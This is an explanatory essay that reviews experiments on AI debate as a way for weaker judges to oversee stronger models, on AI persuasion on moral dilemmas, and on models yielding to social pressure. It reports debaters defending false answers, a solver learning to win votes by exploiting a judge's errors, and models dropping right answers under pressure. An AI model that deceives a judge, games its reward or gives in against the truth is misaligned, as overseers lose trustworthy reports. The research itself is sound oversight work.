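AI debaters did better in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024). Each question came from the same test, was about a science fiction story, and had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could not. Over three rounds the debaters quoted passages to support their answers, and a program marked quotations as genuine if they matched the text.

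People who judged these debates chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 78% after hearing a single consultant and 60% with no help. For AI judges, the figures were 76%, 54% and 48%. People did no better when they could ask the debaters questions between rounds. The researchers read the debates that people had judged wrongly and found that the errors usually came from a weak case by the side that was right, which is also what Aristotle blamed for wrong verdicts. Often that side had picked poor quotations.

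The researchers also made the debaters more persuasive without further training. One model wrote several versions of an argument, sometimes 16 or more, and another picked the one most likely to persuade a judge. The researchers then held a tournament between 20 debaters built from four models and gave each debater two chess-style ratings, one for arguing the true side and one for the false side. Debaters had higher ratings on the true side, and the difference was larger for the more persuasive ones. Judges were also more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive.

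All this depended on the quotation checker. Khan and colleagues point out that without it, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer was right, and a judge who had not read the original could not tell.

### When the judge can see everything

Debaters who have read the story can help a judge just by passing on what it says. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested whether debate also helps when the judge has the same information as the debaters. Three of their nine sets of questions came with a text that only the debaters could read. In the other six, on subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, the judge had all the information the debaters had. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four AI models of varying ability judged.

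With hidden texts, debate again helped every judge except the weakest, although giving the judge the text worked better. When nothing was hidden, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but little or no better than they did alone. On the questions without pictures, GPT-3.5 improved with debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no significant change. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, and Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, were both more accurate without it. Much of the benefit in the story experiments therefore probably came from the quotations. That is a real benefit, since people often consult experts because the experts have read more, but it doesn't show that the judge could tell good reasoning from bad.

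The same researchers separately examined cases in which the advocate argued for the side it would have chosen itself. It chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type. Without an opponent, it convinced the judge about as often when its choice was wrong as when it was right. In the terms used earlier, *a* was close to *b*, so the judge was relying on *q*, the chance that the advocate had picked the true side. With an opponent, judges rejected many more of the wrong choices, but also somewhat more of the right ones.

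Elasky and colleagues looked more closely at what an opponent contributes. In their experiments, an AI model wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual puzzle, and a second copy of the model, the critic, said whether it was correct. A weaker model then judged the solution. In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding the critic raised the judge's score by 14 to 16 points on a scale that gives equal weight to recognising correct and incorrect solutions. In one of those pairings, the gain fell to 7 points when the judge had simpler instructions. The critic made no difference in the other two pairings.

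The three successful pairings met both conditions from the last section. The critic was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less when it had a critic. Among the correct verdicts that the researchers reviewed, gpt-oss-20B, one of these two judges, had done its own checking in 67% to 82% without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one. Adding a critic can apparently reduce a judge's own checking, although five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

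A single critique gave almost all the benefit. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the whole debate. The debates did not seem to work as they do in theory, where an honest opponent exposes a liar one step at a time over a long exchange. They also provide little evidence about critics who have a false case to defend, because these critics were free to agree with the solution.

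### Judges who already have an opinion

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19, such as whether homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Half already held mainstream views about the pandemic and half held sceptical ones. They judged each claim before and after hearing from either one copy of GPT-4o or two opposing copies.

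Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about 7 points. Consultancy left overall accuracy almost unchanged, going from 61.4% to 60.0%, but people with mainstream views became 7 points less accurate while sceptics became 5 points more accurate.

Debate helped people with mainstream views mostly by keeping them from abandoning right answers. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 23% of consultancies but only 9% of debates. Consultancy may have been better at correcting people who were confident and wrong (42% changed their minds, compared with 33% for debate), but that difference could be due to chance.

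The consultancies also serve as a symmetry test. When the consultant argued against the judge's first answer, it changed the judge's mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong, a likelihood ratio of about 1.5. Both groups of judges accepted most of the true corrections (72% among sceptics and 78% among people with mainstream views), but sceptics accepted fewer of the false ones (39% against 61%).

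In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, including supersonic airliners and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary ones). For each topic they wrote ten pairs of statements, one true and one false. About half of the participants started with the right general idea about their topic and half with a wrong one, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated a pair of statements in three turns of up to 100 words each.

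People chose the true statement 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% afterwards, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. After the debate, the truth advantage was 15 points and the likelihood ratio was about 1.4. With a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

The difference between debate and consultancy is less certain than the improvement within the debate group. The percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 people, which are small enough that the final 9-point difference could be due to chance. The debate group also started 10 points lower, so it had more wrong answers to correct.

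After the debate, some people answered a question about a different fact from the same topic, which tested whether they had changed their general view. They were right 58.4% of the time, almost the same as people who answered about the debated fact, but this group was too small to rule out guessing. Judges were right more often when they were confident. Across the debates and the group discussions, 61% of all verdicts were right, compared with 74% of those in which the judge was at least 75% confident.

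Combining several people's verdicts also helped. Accuracy rose from 43.1% to 62.5% with a majority vote among people who had judged the debates, and from 45.8% to 65.3% when confident votes were given more weight. But discussing the debate with one another added nothing to what people had gained from hearing it.

### AI judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, with mixed results. GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, just short of a statistically significant change. Three other commercial models barely changed, and a small open model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72% to 48%. The AI judges had probably seen many of the facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate but could still be misled by one.

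The table compares judges' accuracy in the experiments that tested both consultancy and debate. Where the two groups started at different levels, it gives both starting levels. The truth advantage in the last column includes what the judges already knew, and for Claude Sonnet 4 that prior knowledge accounts for the whole advantage.

| Experiment and judges | Before or without arguments | After consultancy | After debate | Truth advantage in debate |
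|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, people | 60% | 78% | 88% | 76 points |
| Khan and colleagues, AI judge | 48% | 54% | 76% | 52 points |
| Rahman and colleagues, people | 61–63% | 60% | 70% | 40 points |
| Carro and colleagues, people | 41–51% | 49% | 58% | 15 points |
| Carro and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 | 84–85% | 77% | 79% | 58 points |

To make the AI judges more like people with opinions, the researchers instructed some of them to hold a right or wrong belief. Debate seemed to strengthen Claude Sonnet 4's assigned belief in both cases. Its accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when it started with a right belief and fell from 13% to 8% when it started with a wrong one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy rose from 4% to 20% when it started with a wrong belief.

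The researchers also formed panels of three or seven AI judges, which heard a debate and then discussed it. They ran each debate with two versions of the panel, changing one judge's belief so that the majority went from right to wrong. This amounts to a symmetry test of the discussion. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, wrong positions seemed to spread more easily than right ones. In panels of three, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 26% of the time and a wrong one 18%. In panels of seven, the figures were 17% and 9%.

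That difference is only suggestive, because it was not statistically significant once the researchers controlled for the judges' confidence. The majority's influence was much clearer. In panels of three, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. In panels that mixed different models, by contrast, minority judges were more likely to give up wrong answers than right ones. In mixed panels of seven, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. The judges in these panels also had different invented backgrounds, so it is unclear whether the mix of models or of backgrounds helped.

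### Letting the debaters change their minds

A debater who realises that the other side is right still has to keep arguing. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) removed that rule in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*. They collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which two AI models had given different answers, one of them correct. In the debates, each model defended its answer for five turns. In the collaborative version, the models looked for the point that caused their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer.

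Weak AI judges were right 62.1% of the time after the collaboration, 57.0% after reading separate arguments that the two models wrote without seeing each other's, and 49.2% after the debate. Picking one of the two models' answers at random would have given 50%, so the true side had no advantage in these debates.

This result is striking because both debaters defended answers they had reached themselves. In most other debate experiments, the true side is usually also the one the model would have chosen, so some of its advantage may have come from the model arguing for what it believed. But these questions were very hard for the judges, who answered only about 20% correctly on their own, and the debaters were two different models that may not have been equally skilled.

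The collaboration worked by leaving the judge little to decide. The two models agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge almost always accepted their shared answer. If that answer was wrong, the judge got no warning. A judge who always followed the more accurate model in each pair would have been right 64.6% of the time, slightly more often than with the collaboration, but would not know in advance which model that was. Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are honestly looking for the answer, but an advocate with an assigned side is not doing that. Stronger judges also did about 3 or 4 points better with debate.

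### Training AI systems by debate

In all these experiments, the researchers used existing models without further training. The original proposal was to train AI systems through debate, in the hope that they would learn that honest arguments win. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained models this way on competition-style mathematics problems in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. One copy of a Gemini model wrote a solution, another copy argued that it was wrong, and a weaker model cast eight votes on whether the answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic received the rest. The researchers used the answer key to monitor the training, but not in the training itself.

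Trained debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors. When the researchers trained the solver without a critic, the judge approved more of its solutions over time, even as fewer of them were correct. With a critic, the judge's ability to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones stayed roughly steady for much longer. The solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and stayed close to that level, compared with a peak of 72.6% without one. A solver trained with the answer key reached 77.3%.

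The higher peak is a small gain, but the stability could matter more, because without an answer key a developer could not tell when accuracy had started to fall and so would not know when to stop training.

In another experiment, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers. Training gradually overrode the instruction, and the solver became about as accurate as before, with or without a critic. The researchers suggest that it was easier to win votes by solving the problem correctly than by defending a wrong answer. If so, correct answers had an advantage that the solver could discover through trial and error.

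Without a limit of 150 words or fewer, the critic soon won almost every debate, even though many of the solutions it attacked were correct. But the limit left it less room to explain a subtle mistake. When the judge was weaker, letting the solver reply to the critic helped, which suggests that later rounds can help more in training than they did in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues.

A further test separated identifying the right answer from convincing a judge of it. The researchers gave the critic the answer key during training and rewarded it either for labelling solutions correctly or for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The critic learned to label solutions accurately but improved slowly at convincing the judge. The judge may have changed its verdict too rarely, or its votes may have been too erratic for the critic to learn from.

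### Does skill widen the gap or narrow it?

A more skilled advocate can find better evidence for a true claim but can also better hide the flaws in a false one, so the truth advantage could grow or shrink with skill. The tournament between debaters is the best evidence that it grows. But when Khan and colleagues made single consultants more persuasive in the same way, the false side gained more than the true side, and judges became less accurate. The researchers suggest that earlier training had already made the models good at defending right answers, which left more room to improve at defending wrong ones.

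Arithmetic explains part of the contrast. A single consultant can win on both sides of a question, so its truth advantage must shrink toward zero as its win rate approaches 100%. When two copies of a model debate, one wins and the other loses, so the model's overall win rate stays at 50% however skilled it becomes. A truth advantage of up to 100 points therefore remains possible, but it isn't guaranteed.

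Later experiments found less sign that the true side's advantage grows as debaters become more persuasive. Kenton and colleagues (2024) rated five debaters on each side, and all five did better on the true side. When the text was hidden from the judge, the more persuasive debaters had a slightly larger advantage, but there was no clear trend when the judge could see everything. Choosing the most persuasive of four arguments helped a debater win without making judges noticeably more accurate. In the training experiment by Kenton and colleagues (2026), the critic kept the judge from getting worse as the debaters improved, but the judge did not get better.

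Other evidence points towards a shrinking gap. In puzzle experiments by Jones and colleagues, the truth advantage was smaller for AI advocates than for people, which they suggest may be because the AI advocates were more persuasive in general. Elasky and colleagues describe work by Joshua Engels and others on four games in which a weaker AI system supervises a stronger one. For the same difference in ability, the supervisor succeeded most often in debate, but in every game it succeeded less often as the other system grew stronger.

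These results are compatible if extra skill helps the true side mainly when the judge can check the evidence it produces. In the story experiments, a better debater could find a more telling quotation, and the program confirmed that it was in the story. The debater with the wrong answer could search just as hard, but the story usually contained less evidence for that answer. When the judge can't check the evidence, a better debater may only sound more convincing, whichever side they argue.

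When someone talks alone to a chatbot, the evidence suggests that the gap narrows as chatbots become more persuasive. An equally skilled opponent can prevent that, and perhaps reverse it, if the debaters have something like the story to quote from. The evidence for a widening gap is older and narrower, coming from one reading test and from models now far behind the best. A debate about eating meat could include many checkable facts about farms, but no quotation would settle how much a pig's pain matters.

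## Can AI move people towards opposite moral views equally well?

In the closest thing yet to a symmetry test on moral questions, two AI systems moved people almost equally far, one towards judging acts by rules and the other towards judging them by results. In other experiments one direction worked better, though this can depend on the questions and on how the researchers measure changes in people's views. Nobody can tell whether these differences arise because one view is closer to the truth, since there are no agreed answers to check against.

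### ChatGPT and the trolley problem

Much of this research uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch case, you can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge case, you can stop it only by pushing a stranger off a bridge into its path. Most people approve of diverting the trolley and disapprove of pushing the stranger, although both acts kill one person to save five.

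Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked ChatGPT in December 2022, two weeks after its release, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. When they varied the wording slightly, ChatGPT sometimes argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against it. They then showed one of its answers to each of 1,851 Americans, who judged either the switch or the footbridge version of the trolley problem.

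ChatGPT's advice influenced participants' moral judgements in both directions. In the footbridge case, 63% of those who read its argument for pushing the stranger thought it was right to do so, compared with 25% of those who read an argument against. Most participants did not notice this influence. 80% said they would have made the same judgement without the advice, but the judgements participants thought they would have made on their own still leaned towards the advice they had read.

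The researchers analysed only the 41% of participants who could later say both who had advised them and what the advice was. People who followed the advice may be more likely to remember it, so this selection could exaggerate the effect.

The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether advice for and against pushing was equally persuasive. If 44% of people would have approved of pushing without advice, each kind of advice shifted approval by 19 percentage points. If only 25% would have, only the advice in favor of pushing changed the approval rate.

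Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added this comparison in Japan. Eight students rated the arguments beforehand so that he could choose ones that seemed equally persuasive for each side. Without advice, 50.5% of people approved of pulling the switch and 22.5% approved of pushing the stranger. Advice moved people in both directions in the switch case, but had no detectable effect in either direction in the footbridge case, where the effect among Americans had been large. The comparison is slightly weakened because the people without advice came from a separate, earlier survey of 111 people.

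*What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) reports a German experiment in which AI advice moved people towards rule-based choices but not towards consequence-based ones. The 1,168 participants, mostly students, faced a series of dilemmas with advice attributed to an AI system, advice attributed to a human expert, or no advice. ChatGPT wrote all of the advice. When the AI system's advice argued from moral rules, the odds that people chose the rule-based option were 75% higher than with no advice. For a typical person and dilemma, this raised the probability of that choice from about 42% to 56%. When the advice argued from consequences, the probability stayed at 42%. The results were much the same for advice attributed to the human expert.

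This could mean that people find arguments from rules more convincing, but two of the eight dilemmas in the analysis were not moral. One was about whether to take the train or the bus, and it is hard to make a rule-based argument for the bus. In another of Wolff's experiments, on everyday choices between helping others and helping yourself, advice moved people in both directions.

### A conversation with a moral theory

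In these experiments, people read a short piece of advice and could not reply. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) let people converse with the AI. They built two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, the view that some acts are wrong because they break a moral rule, even if they do more good than harm. The other argued from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall.

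The 124 participants first judged 20 dilemmas on their own. A week later, the researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of the two models. Each participant discussed every dilemma with that model, exchanging about 49 messages in all, and judged each dilemma again right after discussing it. Two weeks after that, the participants judged the same dilemmas a third time, alone.

Researchers usually score such dilemmas by counting how often someone accepts the harm. But people can refuse because they care about the rule against harm or because the benefit doesn't move them, and counting doesn't distinguish these reasons. Lyu and colleagues therefore used process dissociation, which Conway and Gawronski introduced for moral dilemmas in 2013. The method requires two kinds of dilemma with similar harmful acts, so they used ten in which the harm does more good than bad and ten in which it doesn't.

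For example, you might ask people whether to torture a prisoner to find a bomb that would kill dozens, and whether to torture one to find a bomb that would only splash a crowd with paint. Someone who judges by consequences will accept torture only to find the deadly bomb, while someone who follows a rule against torture will refuse in both cases.

The method assumes that a person goes by consequences with probability *U*. When they don't, they follow the rule with probability *D*, and otherwise they accept the harm. Let *R* be the share of harms they reject when the benefit is too small, and *r* the share they reject when the benefit is large. Then:

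*R* = *U* + (1 − *U*) × *D*

*r* = (1 − *U*) × *D*

Subtracting one from the other gives *U* = *R* − *r*, and then *D* = *r*/(1 − *U*).

Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms with little benefit and five of the ten with a large one has a *U* of 0.4 and a *D* of 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83. Someone who rejects five of each has a *U* of 0 and a *D* of 0.5. Both rejected half of the harms that would have done more good than bad, so counting only those refusals would treat them as the same, but the first person takes both rules and results more seriously. *D* can't be calculated for anyone who always goes by consequences, because *U* is then 1 and the formula divides by zero. Lyu and colleagues had to leave out one such person from this experiment.

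The table shows the average scores for the inclination that each model argued for. One unit is roughly the usual spread between people.

| Inclination and group | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based, people who talked to the rule-based model | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Consequence-based, people who talked to the consequence-based model | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

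The immediate shifts were nearly equal, at 0.83 and 0.84. Partial eta squared, the share of the variation in scores explained by the change after setting aside stable differences between people, was 0.43 in both groups. Right after the conversations, the group with the rule-based model scored 0.90 standard deviations higher than the other group on the rule-based inclination, and the group with the consequence-based model scored 0.98 standard deviations higher on the consequence-based one. Neither model significantly changed the inclination it was not arguing for.

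The experiment still isn't a strict symmetry test, which needs a claim and its denial. Both models had reason to reject a harm that would bring little benefit. The two inclinations aren't opposites either, as the scoring example shows, and a person could in principle come to care more about both. So the result is about how well one AI system can strengthen two different ways of thinking.

It also isn't clear how deeply people's views changed. Lyu and colleagues believe participants had internalized the arguments, since much of the shift lasted two weeks. But the participants were answering the same 20 dilemmas for the third time, and some may have remembered their earlier answers. Using new dilemmas in the final test would have been more informative.

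### Does it matter which view lasts longer?

Two weeks later, the rule-based shift had faded significantly, but the consequence-based shift had not. Lyu and colleagues conclude that how long the influence lasts depends on the kind of morality involved. A utilitarian might go further and argue that the consequence-based shift lasted because it reflects the better moral theory.

The difference in fading is far too small to support either conclusion. People lost 0.23 of the rule-based shift and 0.16 of the consequence-based one. Only one drop was statistically significant, but that doesn't mean the two drops differ. From the published averages and test results, I estimate that a gap at least this large would appear about 60% of the time if both shifts faded at the same rate.

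Even a large and reliable difference would be only weak evidence for utilitarianism. Slower fading counts as evidence only if it is more likely when utilitarianism is true than when it is false. That might be the case if people keep thinking about an argument after the conversation and drop it when they notice a flaw. If flawed arguments usually fade faster, lasting influence would suggest that an argument is sound. But nobody checked whether these participants thought about the trolley problem again, and there are more mundane explanations. "Save the most lives" is easy to remember, whereas a rule-based answer may depend on the difference between killing someone and letting them die. GPT-4o may also have been better at making one kind of argument.

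If the consequence-based shift had faded faster, a defender of moral rules could have given the same explanation, that the arguments behind it were flawed. Unless we already know which moral view is right in some cases, we can't tell whether true views last longer than false ones.

The equal shifts show only that becoming more inclined towards one of the theories is no sign that it is true. One theory may still be better than the other.

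### From dilemmas to policies

In a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues added a group that judged the dilemmas without AI. The 274 American participants then rated 11 policies that their local government might introduce, including abortion rights, compulsory vaccination, a ban on private gun ownership and the torture of terrorists. The models had not discussed any of these policies with them.

The two models' effects look less alike with this comparison group. The consequence-based model raised people's consequence-based inclination and did not change their rule-based inclination. The rule-based model raised people's rule-based inclination and lowered their consequence-based inclination by about as much.

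The policy results were even more lopsided. Lyu and colleagues estimated how much each model changed people's policy views by changing their moral inclinations. The rule-based model strengthened people's rule-based inclination, which made them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies and lowered their agreement with 10 of them, by 0.2 to 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. The corresponding estimates for the consequence-based model were all too small to distinguish from zero.

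Lyu and colleagues had expected this. In their view, people who think in terms of rules worry about doing something wrong, so they prefer to leave things as they are. People who think in terms of results can still disagree about what the results of a gun ban would be. That would explain why the rule-based model lowered support for policies that usually appeal to opposite political camps. But every policy in the experiment was new, so supporting it always meant supporting change. Asking people about repealing existing policies would help test the explanation.

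These estimates also cover only one route of influence. The rule-based model weakened people's consequence-based inclination too, which could have affected their views of the policies in some other way. So the estimates alone don't show that people who talked to that model ended up more opposed to the policies overall.

Persuasion can thus be symmetrical on one measure but not on another. Two models can be equally good at changing how people judge dilemmas and still have different effects on how those people would vote.

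### Arguing against people's own answers

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, tested whether ChatGPT could reverse a judgement someone had already made. The 130 participants in Japan were aged either 19 to 28 or 65 to 83. Each judged both trolley cases on a six-point scale, then watched a video of ChatGPT writing a case against their answer. The counterarguments were logical rather than emotional and drew on five perspectives.

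Afterwards, 32% of participants reversed their judgement in the switch case and 37% did so in the footbridge case. The researchers had expected fewer reversals in the footbridge case, because people's aversion to pushing someone to his death is thought to be emotional and hard to argue away. People who had found the judgement difficult were more likely to change sides. Older people seemed somewhat more likely to do so, but the difference was not quite significant. General trust in AI made no detectable difference.

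These are large numbers, but the experiment lacked several comparisons needed to interpret them:

- Nobody judged the cases a second time without hearing a counterargument. Moving from "somewhat appropriate" to "somewhat inappropriate" counted as a reversal, and some people would probably have made that small move anyway.
- Nobody heard the same arguments from a person, so the effect may have little to do with AI.
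- Participants' own answers determined which side they heard, so the two audiences differed from the start, as in the chatbot experiment on moral values.

Tamura and colleagues also don't report the reversals separately for each direction. Before the counterarguments, 35 people approved of pushing the stranger and 95 did not. Since 48 people changed sides, at least 13 must have switched to approving. The number could be anywhere from 13 to 48, so we can't tell which direction was easier.

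### Listeners who screen out nonsense

If people weigh the arguments carefully, removing them should make the advice less persuasive. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this with 1,269 people and the footbridge case. When ChatGPT gave reasons, 70% of those advised to push thought it right, compared with 27% of those advised not to. When it gave only a recommendation, the figures were 77% and 23%. Removing the reasons also made no difference when the advice was attributed to a human moral adviser. The researchers suspect that people find the dilemma unpleasant and welcome any way out of it.

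Landes and colleagues used more ordinary problems. In one, you have promised to sell your uncle your old laptop for $200, then find you could get $300 for it online. People gave their view, chatted with an AI adviser about other matters, received its advice on the laptop and answered again.

In the experiment on reasons, the adviser always recommended the selfish option. One group read plausible reasons, for example that the extra money would be useful and that the uncle would probably understand. A second group read only the recommendation and a restatement of the problem. A third group read absurd reasons, including that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, and that fortune-telling squirrels favoured the higher price.

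The absurd reasons backfired, moving people about 7 points away from the selfish option on a 100-point scale, while the bare recommendation moved them about 7 points towards it. The published averages imply a shift of about 10 points for the plausible reasons, but the difference between 7 and 10 was not statistically significant, so good reasons may still have a small benefit. The evidence for the backfire effect is also somewhat tentative, because the researchers had not predicted it.

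People rated the advice with plausible reasons higher and more often said it had made them rethink, but they weren't significantly more likely to follow it. Landes and colleagues think people check whether advice seems "good enough" and follow it if nothing looks badly wrong.

An adviser's record didn't seem to matter either. In another of their experiments, some people first used a version of the AI that gave useless advice. When asked about teammates who weren't doing their share, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three varieties of potted plant. People rated this adviser far below the sensible version, but its advice about a new dilemma persuaded them just as much as the same advice from the sensible version.

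Listeners who only screen out nonsense will tend to be persuaded equally well of either view by any advocate skilled enough to avoid obvious blunders on both sides. The argument for the true side may still be better, but that doesn't make it more persuasive to these listeners.

In the puzzle experiments, though, conversations with reasons persuaded far more people than messages without any, and AI systems are most persuasive on political issues when they offer many facts. An argument about a puzzle can tell people something they didn't know, but most people don't need an argument to see that $300 is more than $200. The "good" reasons in these moral experiments were also only a few sentences long and fairly ordinary. Better reasons, or longer conversations like those in Lyu and colleagues' experiments, might have made more difference.

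People's ratings of moral advice are a poor measure of its quality. Landes and colleagues cite a study by Dillion and colleagues, *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* (2025), in which people rated an AI system's advice as more moral, thoughtful and correct than an expert's. These ratings are impressions, and fluent writing could produce them for either side of a question. Ratings also don't predict persuasion very well. In the first experiment by Landes and colleagues, people rated the quality of selfish advice at 39 out of 100 and altruistic advice at 79, but in the next experiment the selfish advice moved people further.

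### Without an answer key

That last result looks like a failed symmetry test, with selfish advice moving people more than altruistic advice. Counting movement in either direction, selfish advice changed people's answers by 22 points on average and altruistic advice changed them by 15. The net shift towards the advice was about 18 points for selfish advice and 9 for altruistic advice.

But people mostly leaned towards altruism to begin with. In the later experiment with the same dilemmas, they started at about 75 on a scale where 100 is fully altruistic. If they started there in this experiment too, selfish advice could move them up to 75 points and altruistic advice only 25. Selfish advice then moved them about 23% of the available distance and altruistic advice about 35%, so altruistic advice had the larger effect on this measure, though neither measure is obviously the right one.

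Tests with factual questions have the same problem of scale, but researchers can at least tell who ended up closer to the truth. When an AI system argued people out of their answers to the physics puzzles, the researchers could tell which people it had corrected and which it had misled. Tamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't do this for the people who changed their minds about the footbridge. Some of these people may have seen a good point they had missed, and others may have given in to an AI system that sounded confident.

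The advantage for rule-based advice in Wolff's experiment is just as hard to interpret, because three different explanations would produce the same results. Moral rules might be correct, and people might recognise this when someone reminds them of the rules. People might instead prefer whichever answer leaves them less responsible for a death, or ChatGPT might write better arguments from rules than from consequences.

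The laptop case comes closest to having an agreed answer. If you are sure that you should keep your promise to your uncle, you can treat the altruistic side as true and calculate a truth advantage from the results. Someone who thinks the uncle would rather you took the extra $100 would get the same number with the opposite sign.

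## Can AI systems tell better moral arguments from worse ones?

AI systems often change their moral verdicts for morally irrelevant reasons, such as where the instructions appear in the prompt. One large experiment tested whether social pressure moves their moral answers in the right direction more easily than in the wrong one, and found no difference. But because of a problem with its moral questions, the experiment would probably have found no difference even if there were one.

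People seem to respond much the same way to either side of a moral question, so one proposal is to have an AI system hear both sides and judge which made the better case. It could read thousands of arguments without fatigue, and researchers could rerun it repeatedly to look for bias. But an AI judge that either side can persuade equally well is no more useful than a human one, so it needs to take the symmetry test too.

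### Pressure towards the right answer and away from it

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) gave nine language models 1,000 factual questions and 2,000 moral ones, each with two possible answers. The moral questions came from ETHICS, a widely used set of short scenarios with standard answers, or labels. Kim and Flanigan treat these labels as a reference point, not as the moral truth.

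Each model answered a question, then answered it again with a note favouring one of the answers. Some notes said leading experts had declared it "the only correct answer", and others said almost everyone had chosen it, but none included a reason. The researchers counted how often a note for the right answer corrected a model that had been wrong, and how often a note for the wrong answer misled a model that had been right. They divided the first rate by the second to get a number much like the likelihood ratio. A value of 1 means the model was corrected and misled at the same rate.

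On factual questions, the notes corrected 40.2% of wrong answers and overturned 31.8% of right ones. On moral questions, the figures were 36.8% and 37.1%. The ratio of the first rate to the second, averaged across the nine models, was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that on moral questions the models do not distinguish notes that push toward the right answer from notes that push toward the wrong one.

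The evidence for the factual advantage is weaker than it sounds. Dividing the average rates gives a ratio of only 1.26, three of the nine models had ratios below 1, and the difference between the factual and moral ratios was barely statistically significant.

### Why the moral ratio would be close to 1 anyway

Before any pressure, the models matched the moral labels 50.3% of the time on average, about the same as guessing. The table shows each model's accuracy without pressure and its ratio.

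| Model | Factual accuracy | Factual ratio | Moral accuracy | Moral ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 53.0% | 1.05 | 53.4% | 1.11 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.8% | 0.97 | 52.1% | 0.92 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.2% | 1.32 | 50.3% | 0.96 |
| Qwen3-14B | 71.2% | 0.75 | 50.1% | 1.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 72.8% | 0.85 | 49.7% | 1.12 |
| Mistral-24B | 74.3% | 2.25 | 49.8% | 1.01 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3% | 1.43 | 47.9% | 0.92 |
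| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.6% | 2.43 | 49.4% | 1.12 |
| GPT-4o | 84.7% | 3.26 | 48.6% | 1.17 |

Both rates in the ratio measure how often a model gives up its own answer when a note recommends the other one. They differ only in whether the original answer was labelled right or wrong. Suppose someone had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, and a model gives up 37% of its answers under pressure. It would give up about 37% of the answers labelled right and about 37% of those labelled wrong, so the ratio would be about 1 however good or bad the model's moral judgement was.

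The factual results show the same pattern. The two models with factual accuracy closest to chance had factual ratios of 1.05 and 0.97, while GPT-4o had both the highest accuracy and the highest ratio. Chance accuracy removes the main reason to expect a ratio other than 1, although a model's right answers could still be harder to change than its wrong ones.

The models do not seem to have found the moral questions so hard that they had to guess, because they agreed with each other far more often than independent guessers would. The counts in the paper imply that at least seven of the nine models gave the same answer to about two-thirds of the moral questions, whereas coin tosses would produce that much agreement on only 18%. Yet even on the questions where the models agreed, their answers matched the labels only 51% of the time. On factual questions, the match rose from 69% overall to 78%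 where the models agreed.

Published scores on similar questions are also much higher. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1-8B, which Kim and Flanigan also tested, scored 65% on the commonsense part of ETHICS. Its score rose to 86% with a method that draws out a model's answers without human labels. On the commonsense questions in *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with the same categories, GPT-4o scored 94% and GPT-4o-mini 91%, each after seeing eight examples.

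Some parts of ETHICS do produce chance scores. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model given no examples scored 71% on commonsense but 50% on both justice and deontology. The last two scores didn't change when the researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make it more or less consequentialist, so the model may have been giving the same answer to every question in those categories. But even if GPT-4o got 94% of the commonsense questions right and guessed on the other three categories, it would score 61% overall, above the 48.6% that Kim and Flanigan found.

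Something therefore probably went wrong between the benchmark and the experiment. Turning the scenarios into two-option questions may have removed information that the models needed. Or the models may have favoured one option whatever the question, which would make them agree with each other and still score 50%. Either way, we can't use the experiment to determine whether the models are blind to direction on moral questions, because its labels don't reliably indicate which direction is right.

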